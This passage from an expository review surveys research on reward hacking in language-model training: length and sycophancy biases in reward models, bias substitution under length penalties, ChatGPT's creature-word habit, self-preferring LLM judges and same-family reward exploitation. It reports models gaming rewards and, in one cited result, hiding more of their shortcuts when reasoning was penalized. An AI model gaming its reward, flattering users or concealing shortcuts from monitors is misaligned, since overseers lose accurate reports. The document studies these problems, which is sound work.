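| Win rate after training with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

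The formula did about as well as the reward model on all three datasets.

The reward models' scores correlated strongly with answer length, at 0.55 to 0.72. The researchers balanced the training pairs so that preferred answers were, on average, no longer than rejected ones. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Apparently the original model had learned little besides a preference for length.

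Length bias also occurs outside standard RLHF. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports it in reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. These models prefer longer steps even when the logic is the same. The survey also reports length bias in direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

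### When extra length is useful

A longer answer may contain more information, in which case a reward model is right to prefer it. Singhal and colleagues raise this possibility, and some of their results support it. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length formula wrote answers averaging 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. The judges therefore weren't simply choosing longer answers, and training for length must have changed the content too.

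The researchers think the KL penalty was responsible. Padding and repetition would take the policy far from its starting model, so it may have been easier to lengthen answers by describing things in more detail. Without the KL penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens but won only 53% of comparisons.

However, much of the length that the WebGPT reward model encouraged seems to have been useless. When the researchers continually rescaled the rewards during training, the answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230. The judges preferred these shorter answers 49% of the time, even though they may be biased toward long ones. On RLCD, where answers were already much shorter, rescaling reduced the average from 94 tokens to 82. The win rate against the standard policy was only 41%, so some of the quality that the standard policy had gained was lost.

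Length is an artifact only when an answer is longer than its content needs. A reward model can't learn that distinction from pairs in which longer answers also tend to be more informative. Testing whether it has learned the distinction requires pairs that differ in length but not in content.

### Testing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features:

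- Length: more words for the same content.
- Structure: lists in place of prose.
- Jargon: technical terms that the answer doesn't need.
- Sycophancy: agreeing with the user or praising the question.
- Vagueness: many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

For each of 100 questions per feature, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to strengthen the feature, and then rewrite that version to weaken the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other, rather than the first rewrite with the original, because rewriting can also change other things, such as how smoothly the text reads. Any such side effects should be similar in both rewrites and largely cancel out.

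The isolation isn't perfect. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of eight labelled points and the specific one is ordinary prose. A reward model that favors structured text might score the vague answer higher for that reason alone.

Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. For vagueness, which needed expert knowledge, the judges were authors of the paper. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these votes with the choices of four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. On average across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

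The conflicts were of different kinds:

- The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. The models rewarded length that people disliked.
- They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. On average, they were close to indifferent to jargon, so this looks more like a blind spot than a reward. They disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs, and choices with no relation to people's would have produced a similar rate of about 49%.
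- They chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs and again disagreed with people more than half of the time.
- They chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and disagreed with them in only 12.6%.
- They chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people, who chose it about half of the time. But they often chose it in different pairs, so they still disagreed with people in 40.6%.

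The reward models reproduced human preferences about structure quite accurately, but training against them could still lead to too many lists, because comparing two answers can't reveal repetition across many.

The researchers also tested three large chat models as judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. These models are far more capable than the four reward models, so greater capacity doesn't by itself prevent this bias. But they were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

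The rates of disagreement depend on noisy human votes. The paper's agreement figures imply that, among pairs with a clear majority, the vote was unanimous for only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Another three people might often have reached a different verdict, so even a perfect reward model would appear to disagree with people. Noise is less likely to explain the gap between 60.1% and 33.7% on length, because random votes would pull the human figure toward 50%. People's real dislike of the longer answers may therefore be even stronger.

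### What the training preferences explain

The reward models may have learned to favor these features from the human preference labels in the Skywork data. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of the roughly 80,000 training pairs. When only one of the two answers was structured, people preferred it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time.

For jargon, the reward models' rate of 47.5% is closer to the rate in the training labels than to the 20.9% in the rewritten pairs. This is probably because jargon often accompanies expert content in ordinary answers. People may have preferred the content, while the reward models learned not to penalize the jargon. In the rewritten pairs, the content was about the same, so people could see that the jargon added nothing. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that isolating a feature made it more noticeable.

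The training labels explain less about length and vagueness. Their correlation with these features was about the same as in the rewritten pairs, where people disliked longer answers, but the reward models still favored length. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with those of a reward model. The researchers conclude that reward models can amplify subtle patterns in their data. But counting one feature at a time can't show what a model learned from combinations of features, or what it favored before preference training.

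### Teaching reward models to reject the five features

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with additional training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the answer people had rejected. The reward model then learned to prefer the answer people had chosen over the altered one. For each feature, 500 to 1,000 such pairs were enough to change the model's preferences.

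| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose the answer with more of it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 points | −17.0 points | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 points | −3.4 points | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 points | +3.8 points | −11.0 to 18.7 |
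| Structure | −10.0 points | +4.7 points | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance. The new pairs always penalize the feature, even if the reward model did not overvalue it before. This would explain why disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which the reward models had chosen no more often than people did.

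The researchers also trained reward models on pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together. These models chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, still well above the human rate of 33.7%. The rate at which they chose the answer with more jargon fell to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Their average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%.

The test pairs came from the same rewriting instructions as the new training pairs, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4o's way of adding jargon or vagueness. The researchers also didn't train a policy against the corrected reward models, so it is unclear whether a chat model would have become less vague or developed some other feature that raised its score.

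### A length penalty that shifted the problem

Lamparth and colleagues did train policies after correcting for a bias. They used a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward model from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and subtracted a charge for length from the reward:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

Here $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens, so when λ is 4, every 100 tokens reduces the reward by 4 points. The researchers ran the training four times for each value of λ (0, 4 and 8).

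As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without giving options, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct. For a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the chance that the model stated more confidence in the correct one fell from 72% to 65%.

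Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another. Leaving out expressions of doubt shortens an answer, which reduces the length penalty. It may also raise the answer's score, because reward models tend to favor confident answers.

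The rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, which may have a more direct cause. For example, a model that has to be brief may skip reasoning that would have led it to the right answer. Multiple-choice accuracy held up, so the model probably hadn't lost much knowledge. To separate the two causes, researchers could train with a reward model that doesn't favor confidence and see whether accuracy on TriviaQA still falls.

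It is also hard to predict which feature will replace the one a penalty suppresses. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight chat models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training runs, even though this difference suggested that a length penalty might increase it.

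The face generators in Pathak and Dufour's experiments similarly developed new artifacts when frozen classifiers penalized the old ones. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a related result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run whose reward also depended on the model's written reasoning, terms related to reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts) became 61% less frequent, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

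### Why tests of the reward model miss the shift

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts it onto another feature. The argument has three steps:

1. The result of the test depends only on the answers in the set, their features, the scores they get before and after the correction, and at most their true quality.
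2. The policy that comes out of training also depends on the model it started from. Training only reweights that model's answers according to their rewards.
3. If only the starting model changes, the test result stays exactly the same, but the effect of the correction on the trained policy can be completely different.

Suppose a reward model gives equal bonuses for long answers and for confident ones, and each bonus makes an answer four times as likely after training. A correction removes the bonus for length. Starting model A produces equal numbers of long confident, long hedged, short confident and short hedged answers. Starting model B tends to hedge when it writes at length, so 40% of its answers are long and hedged, 40% are short and confident, and the other two kinds make up 10% each.

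| | Starting model A | Starting model B |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers, trained on the original reward | 80% | 65% |
| Long answers, trained on the corrected reward | 50% | 32% |
| Confident answers, trained on the original reward | 80% | 65% |
| Confident answers, trained on the corrected reward | 80% | 80% |

The correction only shortens model A's answers, but it makes model B's both shorter and more confident, because the length bonus had been favoring long, hedged answers. The corrected reward model is the same in both cases, so it would get the same result on any fixed test.

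In their proof, Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models for which the same correction has four different outcomes. In the first, true quality improves and no other unwanted feature changes. In the second, quality improves but another unwanted feature changes too. In the third, another unwanted feature changes and quality doesn't improve, which is bias substitution. In the fourth, quality falls without any such change because the correction goes too far, which can happen when it removes all reward for length, even where length was informative.

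The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. But the researchers also found problems in practice when they tested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. On a set of general instructions, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. This figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five favored longer answers. When the researchers used the corrected scores to choose the best of several solutions, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one model.

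A second theorem is that testing the trained policies can distinguish the four outcomes. The test requires training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing the policies' own answers for true quality and every unwanted feature. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which use the same comparisons. In practice, developers need a trustworthy measure of quality and have to know which features to track, because a policy can still exploit a feature that nobody measured.

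### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that a bias had gone away without another taking its place.

In five of them, including Singhal and colleagues' study of length, true quality fell in at least one setting. Two of those five come from Lamparth and colleagues' tests of the published methods. Twelve other works tested trained policies and found improvements, but didn't report the effect on a stated set of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure how the policy's true quality changed. No work measured the confidence of a trained policy's answers, although confidence is one of the features most likely to change when a penalty shortens answers.

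Some of the corrections in the twelve works with improvements may have succeeded completely, but the published results can't rule out a shift to another bias.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing every correction on at least two different starting models, either with a short training run or by using the reward model to pick the best of several answers. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should also report whether the correction changed the overall scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on training as halving the weight of the KL penalty, but a test based on rankings can't detect it because the rankings stay the same.

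## ChatGPT's goblins and other verbal habits

Developers can test a reward model for known biases, such as length, but a policy can pick up a habit that nobody thought to measure. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one of the rewards used in training.

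### A reward that favored creatures

OpenAI found the problem after users complained in November 2025 that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. No test score or training metric had revealed it. The company checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

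The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so they were nearly 80 times as common per response with it as without it.

The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which might have explained the difference, so OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. A reward unaffected by these words would have favored them in about half.

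This doesn't show that the reward responded to the words themselves, because outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding or removing only the creature, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and length. Either way, outputs with goblins scored higher on average, so training made them more likely.

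### How the habit spread

Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. For example, if they rose from 1% to 5% of Nerdy outputs, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.05% of other outputs. A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change in one setting can carry over to others. The formula for the RLHF optimum doesn't predict this because it applies to each prompt separately. Under the formula, goblins would stay as rare as in the starting model wherever mentioning them didn't affect the reward.

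OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward makes the model use creature words more often. Developers then use some of its outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, so the model uses the words even more. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

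In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a loop of this kind strengthens a trait. They gave language models a trait such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained the original model on the latest model's outputs. The trait usually persisted or faded. In 270 runs that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, the trait became clearly stronger in only 12.

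The trait did grow reliably when the researchers used direct preference optimization and marked the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. These pairs favor whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original. But the growth mostly disappeared when each round started again from the original model. Fine-tuning data can therefore probably pass a habit from one model to the next, but further growth may also require a reward. However, a single word might behave differently from a broad trait. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports that surface markers become more frequent under repeated self-training.

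GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is consistent with a feedback loop through the fine-tuning data, but the faulty reward may also have contributed, because training of GPT-5.5 began before OpenAI found the cause.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids any mention of goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. It suppresses the habit in Codex without changing the model.

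### Why a slight preference is enough

A single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming, as OpenAI notes, so people judging single answers have as little reason to object to it as a reward model does. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for, and point out that identifying one takes repeated observations. They propose measuring the share of answers that contain the expression and the share in which a judge finds it unnecessary or inappropriate. The second measure could miss the goblins, because a judge might find each one acceptable.

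Even a very slight preference can produce a strong habit. Suppose that people prefer an answer with a creature metaphor 52% of the time, all else being equal. A reward model that learns this exactly gives such answers a lead of

$$\ln\frac{0.52}{0.48} \approx 0.08$$

Suppose also that the starting model uses creature metaphors in 1% of its answers, and that β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.02. At the RLHF optimum, the odds of a creature metaphor rise by a factor of exp(0.08/0.02), or about 55, and its share of answers becomes

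$$\frac{0.01\, e^{4}}{0.01\, e^{4} + 0.99} \approx 0.36$$

People labeled their preferences when creatures appeared in one answer in a hundred. They might feel differently once creatures appear in more than a third, but the reward model still relies on the old labels.

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the lead is the same for every prompt, and that the metaphor doesn't tend to accompany anything else that affects the score. With β at 0.1, the share would reach only 2.2%. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the Nerdy reward's preference, so we can't check this example against the actual growth in goblins.

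A preference this slight is easy to miss. To distinguish 52% from 50% with reasonable confidence, developers would need about 2,500 comparisons between answers that differ only in the metaphor.

### Overused words and preference training

Before the goblins, the best-known verbal habit of chat models was the word "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words, including "delves" and "underscores", that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT used more often than people did. The words were far rarer in the kinds of text that models train on, such as news and Wikipedia, so ChatGPT probably wasn't just reproducing the frequencies in its training data. An experiment testing whether people prefer abstracts with these words was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of "delve".

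Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the base version of a small Llama model with the version given instruction and preference training. When both continued the same abstracts, "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the trained version's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

The researchers also recruited people in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that the trained version favored, and the other had few. In 4,039 ratings, participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

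This is close to the 52% in the example above. The result is statistically significant if every rating is independent, but the evidence is weaker in a second analysis by Juzek and Ward, which allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%.

The abstracts in a pair also differed in many words, so the preference for any one word was presumably smaller. If four words contributed equally to the lead, each would account for about 0.024, enough to raise a habit's frequency from 1% to only about 3% when β is 0.02. In pairs that involved "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, participants chose the abstract with more of the favored words only 46.6% of the time. A preference for "nuanced" therefore doesn't explain its rise, unless people liked the word until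 it became a familiar sign of AI writing.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase "rather than" was seven times as frequent in 2026 papers on natural language processing as in those from 2019. When the language model GPT-6 Sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, it used the phrase about twice as often as the 2026 authors did.

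Two of the researchers labelled individual uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing where they came from. Each found roughly one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, but of the 116 uses that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both. Papers from 2026 used the phrase eight times on average, so any given reader would probably be annoyed at least once in about half of them. Labels for individual uses would therefore be a poor way to train a reward model to penalize this fault.

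Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the judges behind open preference datasets favor the "rather than" construction. Open reward models also score the same sentence higher with the "rather than" clause than without it. The researchers conjecture that comparing two answers can capture the benefit of a single use but not the harm of many uses across a text.

Their most direct test didn't support this explanation. Tülu 3 8B is an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The papers it wrote from 2026 titles and abstracts contained the phrase 0.44 times per 1,000 words after supervised fine-tuning and 0.22 times after preference training. The phrase appeared only about two dozen times at each stage, so the drop may be due to chance, but there was no sign of an increase. The researchers suspect that the habit comes from the preference data and training objectives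 of commercial models, which outsiders can't examine.

Other evidence also points to training after the base model, but doesn't show which stage is responsible. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that models overuse several constructions known to be hard to read. In the Olmo family of open models, this overuse increases from the base model to the instruction-following model and again to the reasoning model.

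Penalizing one phrase might only lead a model to use another. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers based on 2026 abstracts in response to a critical review, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. However, the models seldom replaced a deleted "rather than" with another contrast in the same sentence.

### Habits without a clear reward

Some habits spread even though the reward doesn't favor them. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) trained a small language model to argue about moral dilemmas, using the model's own comparisons between answers as the reward. The paper tracked 101 features of wording and layout, and estimated how each was associated with scoring higher or lower than other answers to the same prompt.

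Among the features that changed consistently and had a clear link to the score, 82% moved in the rewarded direction. Words such as "must" and "should" received the largest bonus and became much more common. But bullet points became more common even though answers with more of them scored slightly lower. The same happened with language that echoed the scholarly persona in the model's instructions.

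The penalty for bullet points was slight, so other effects could outweigh it. Bullet points replaced numbered lists and nested headings as the answers became more direct, and they may have spread as part of a style that scored well overall. Sinha and colleagues describe a drift toward outputs that are already common, which could also have contributed to the spread.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme habit in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model trained in the study. In the study's task, an assistant knows something sensitive, such as a leak of the user's personal data, and can disclose or conceal it. After training, the model opened nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you".

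Many of these answers were truthful, and the researchers suggest that the opener earned a high reward whatever came after it. If so, the opener was a rewarded habit, like the goblins. But the model may have picked it up before reinforcement learning, when it learned to imitate preferred answers. To help settle this, researchers could measure how common the opener was before reinforcement learning and how the reward model scores the same answer with and without it.

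Overuse can also develop without a reward model. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned only to imitate human feedback on essays. The model repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the human feedback did, and 41.5% of its comments contained questions, compared with 27% in its training data.

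## Policies judged by reward models from their own family

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, changing its output to a single score, and training it on preferences. They may build the policy from the same pretrained model or from another in its family, meaning a series such as Llama or Qwen that one developer trains in similar ways on similar data. The reward model might then share the policy's blind spots and fail to penalize the flaws that the policy tends to produce. This is plausible because image classifiers can have blind spots specific to their architecture. If it is right, using a reward model from another family would be a simple safeguard.

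Reward models keep some biases from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Llama and Gemma already differed in the same direction before any preference training. But this doesn't show that a policy from the same family can exploit such biases.

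### Judges that favor their own answers

The best-known evidence for the idea concerns chat models that judge other models' answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then choose between two summaries without being told which model wrote each one. For any two of these models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries added up to more than 100%. If the models judged only on quality, the rates would add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4's summaries were better than GPT-3.5's in 70% of pairs, GPT-4 would choose its own in 70% of pairs and GPT-3.5 would choose its own in 30%.

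The models could also recognize their own summaries to some extent, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at this, self-preference changed in proportion. They suspect that models favor their own text because they recognize it, but note that the correlation doesn't prove this.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) later found a large confound in measurements of self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to assess answers to it, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. They measured how often judges chose their own wrong answers, then subtracted how often the judges chose another model's wrong answers to the same questions. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. When they repeated the news experiments,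 GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries.

The remaining bias was stronger in some larger models. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers.

Judges also favor answers from other models in their family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. Qwen's answers were the best in the test, so strong support from Qwen judges would not by itself show favoritism. The researchers therefore compared the support each family's answers got from judges inside and outside the family. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from Qwen judges and 54.4% from the others. The average advantage across the four families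 was 6.7 points. Much of it may come from familiarity, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar bias on medical questions, where every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the text itself.

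### Mistakes that models have in common

A preference for familiar text is different from a shared blind spot. To miss the policy's mistakes, a critic would have to make similar ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this similarity, called CAPA, for multiple-choice questions:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

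Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, adds up the products over all options, and averages the result over all questions. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If every question has k options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, then

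$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

For example, suppose that two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and always give one option a probability of 1. By chance, both would be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong answer 3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, CAPA is 0.24 / 0.48, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

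Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to calculate how similar each judge was to each model. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. These models also tended to be more accurate, but the correlations for individual judges were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy.

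In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself.

Choosing a judge from another developer may not avoid this problem. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy, compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two of their 349 models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer was associated with an increase of about 7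 percentage points, and sharing an architecture with about 8. Most of the excess agreement therefore also occurs between unrelated models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this costs when several models vote on which of two answers is better. If n judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes contain roughly as much independent information as

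$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten votes from small open models had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The errors of leading commercial models were more strongly correlated, at 0.42 between providers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

Some of this correlation may come from wrong reference labels. If 4% of the labels are wrong and two judges each disagree with the labels 8% of the time, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.43 even if their real mistakes were independent, because both would disagree with most of the wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changed their estimate, but they report this check for the small open models, which were right only 63% of the time. Wrong labels would affect those models' correlation much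 less.

### Reward-model ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, a combination of several should be harder to exploit. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this benefit depends on separate pretraining. They pretrained five language models of the same design, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each, using the same preference data.

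The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new preference pairs, but they disagreed more about answers that one of them had selected as best. Sharing the selector's pretraining led reward models to overestimate these answers too, so they scored them higher than the others did.

In one test, the researchers used reward models to choose the best of several summaries. The chosen summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences decided the winners, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

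Pretraining reward models separately didn't remove every fault they shared. In a chat task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data contained lists. After reinforcement learning against five separately pretrained reward models, about half of the policy's answers did. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved far from the preference data, to outputs on which all the reward models made the same wrong extrapolation.

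### A direct test of family ties in training

The results so far don't show whether a policy can exploit a reward model from its own family more easily than one from another family. Self-preference alone wouldn't make exploitation easier, because training compares a policy's answers only with one another. If a reward model adds 0.1 to every answer from its own family, all of the policy's answers get the same bonus, so it cancels out.

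Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this question directly with policies and reward models built from three pretrained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each policy first learned to imitate the same example conversations. The three policies then wrote equal numbers of answers for the preference data, and all the reward models trained on the same pool, so none saw more answers from its own family than from either of the others.

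The policy trained on a proxy reward. A more trusted gold reward, the average score from two reward models with 8 billion parameters, showed whether answers had really improved and supplied the preference labels. As a check, the researchers also used judges from the Gemma family, which agreed with the gold reward on about 85% of pairs.

With 20,000 preference pairs, the Qwen reward model reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for Llama and 78.6% for OLMo. This advantage could have been mistaken for an effect of family, so Wang and colleagues trained another Qwen reward model on only 3,000 pairs. For reinforcement learning, they used Qwen and Llama reward models that were both 79.8% accurate.

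In economics, rent-seeking means obtaining income without creating matching value. Wang and colleagues use "rent" for the amount by which an answer's proxy reward exceeds its gold reward, with both measured in standard deviations. Their capture index is the share of the gain in proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't confirm:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

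An index of 0 means that the whole gain in proxy reward is real, 1 means that none of it is, and anything above 1 means that the answers have become worse. When the researchers trained the Qwen policy against the Qwen reward model, the gold reward rose by about 1.2 standard deviations. The index was 0.41, which implies that the proxy reward rose by about 2.0 standard deviations, since 1 − 1.2/2.0 is 0.4.

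In a first set of tests, the policies wrote up to 256 answers to each question and the reward model picked the best, but the policies didn't learn from the reward models. Reward models gave answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more rent than reward models from other families did. This advantage was present with a single answer and barely changed as the number of answers grew. For the reward models of equal accuracy, the capture index was only 0.006 higher within families.

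The researchers then used reinforcement learning on all four combinations of Qwen and Llama, with three runs of each. The table shows the capture index early in training (at a KL divergence of 4 from the starting policy) and after 600 steps.

| Policy | Reward model | Capture index, early | Capture index, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | Llama | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.45 | 0.61 |
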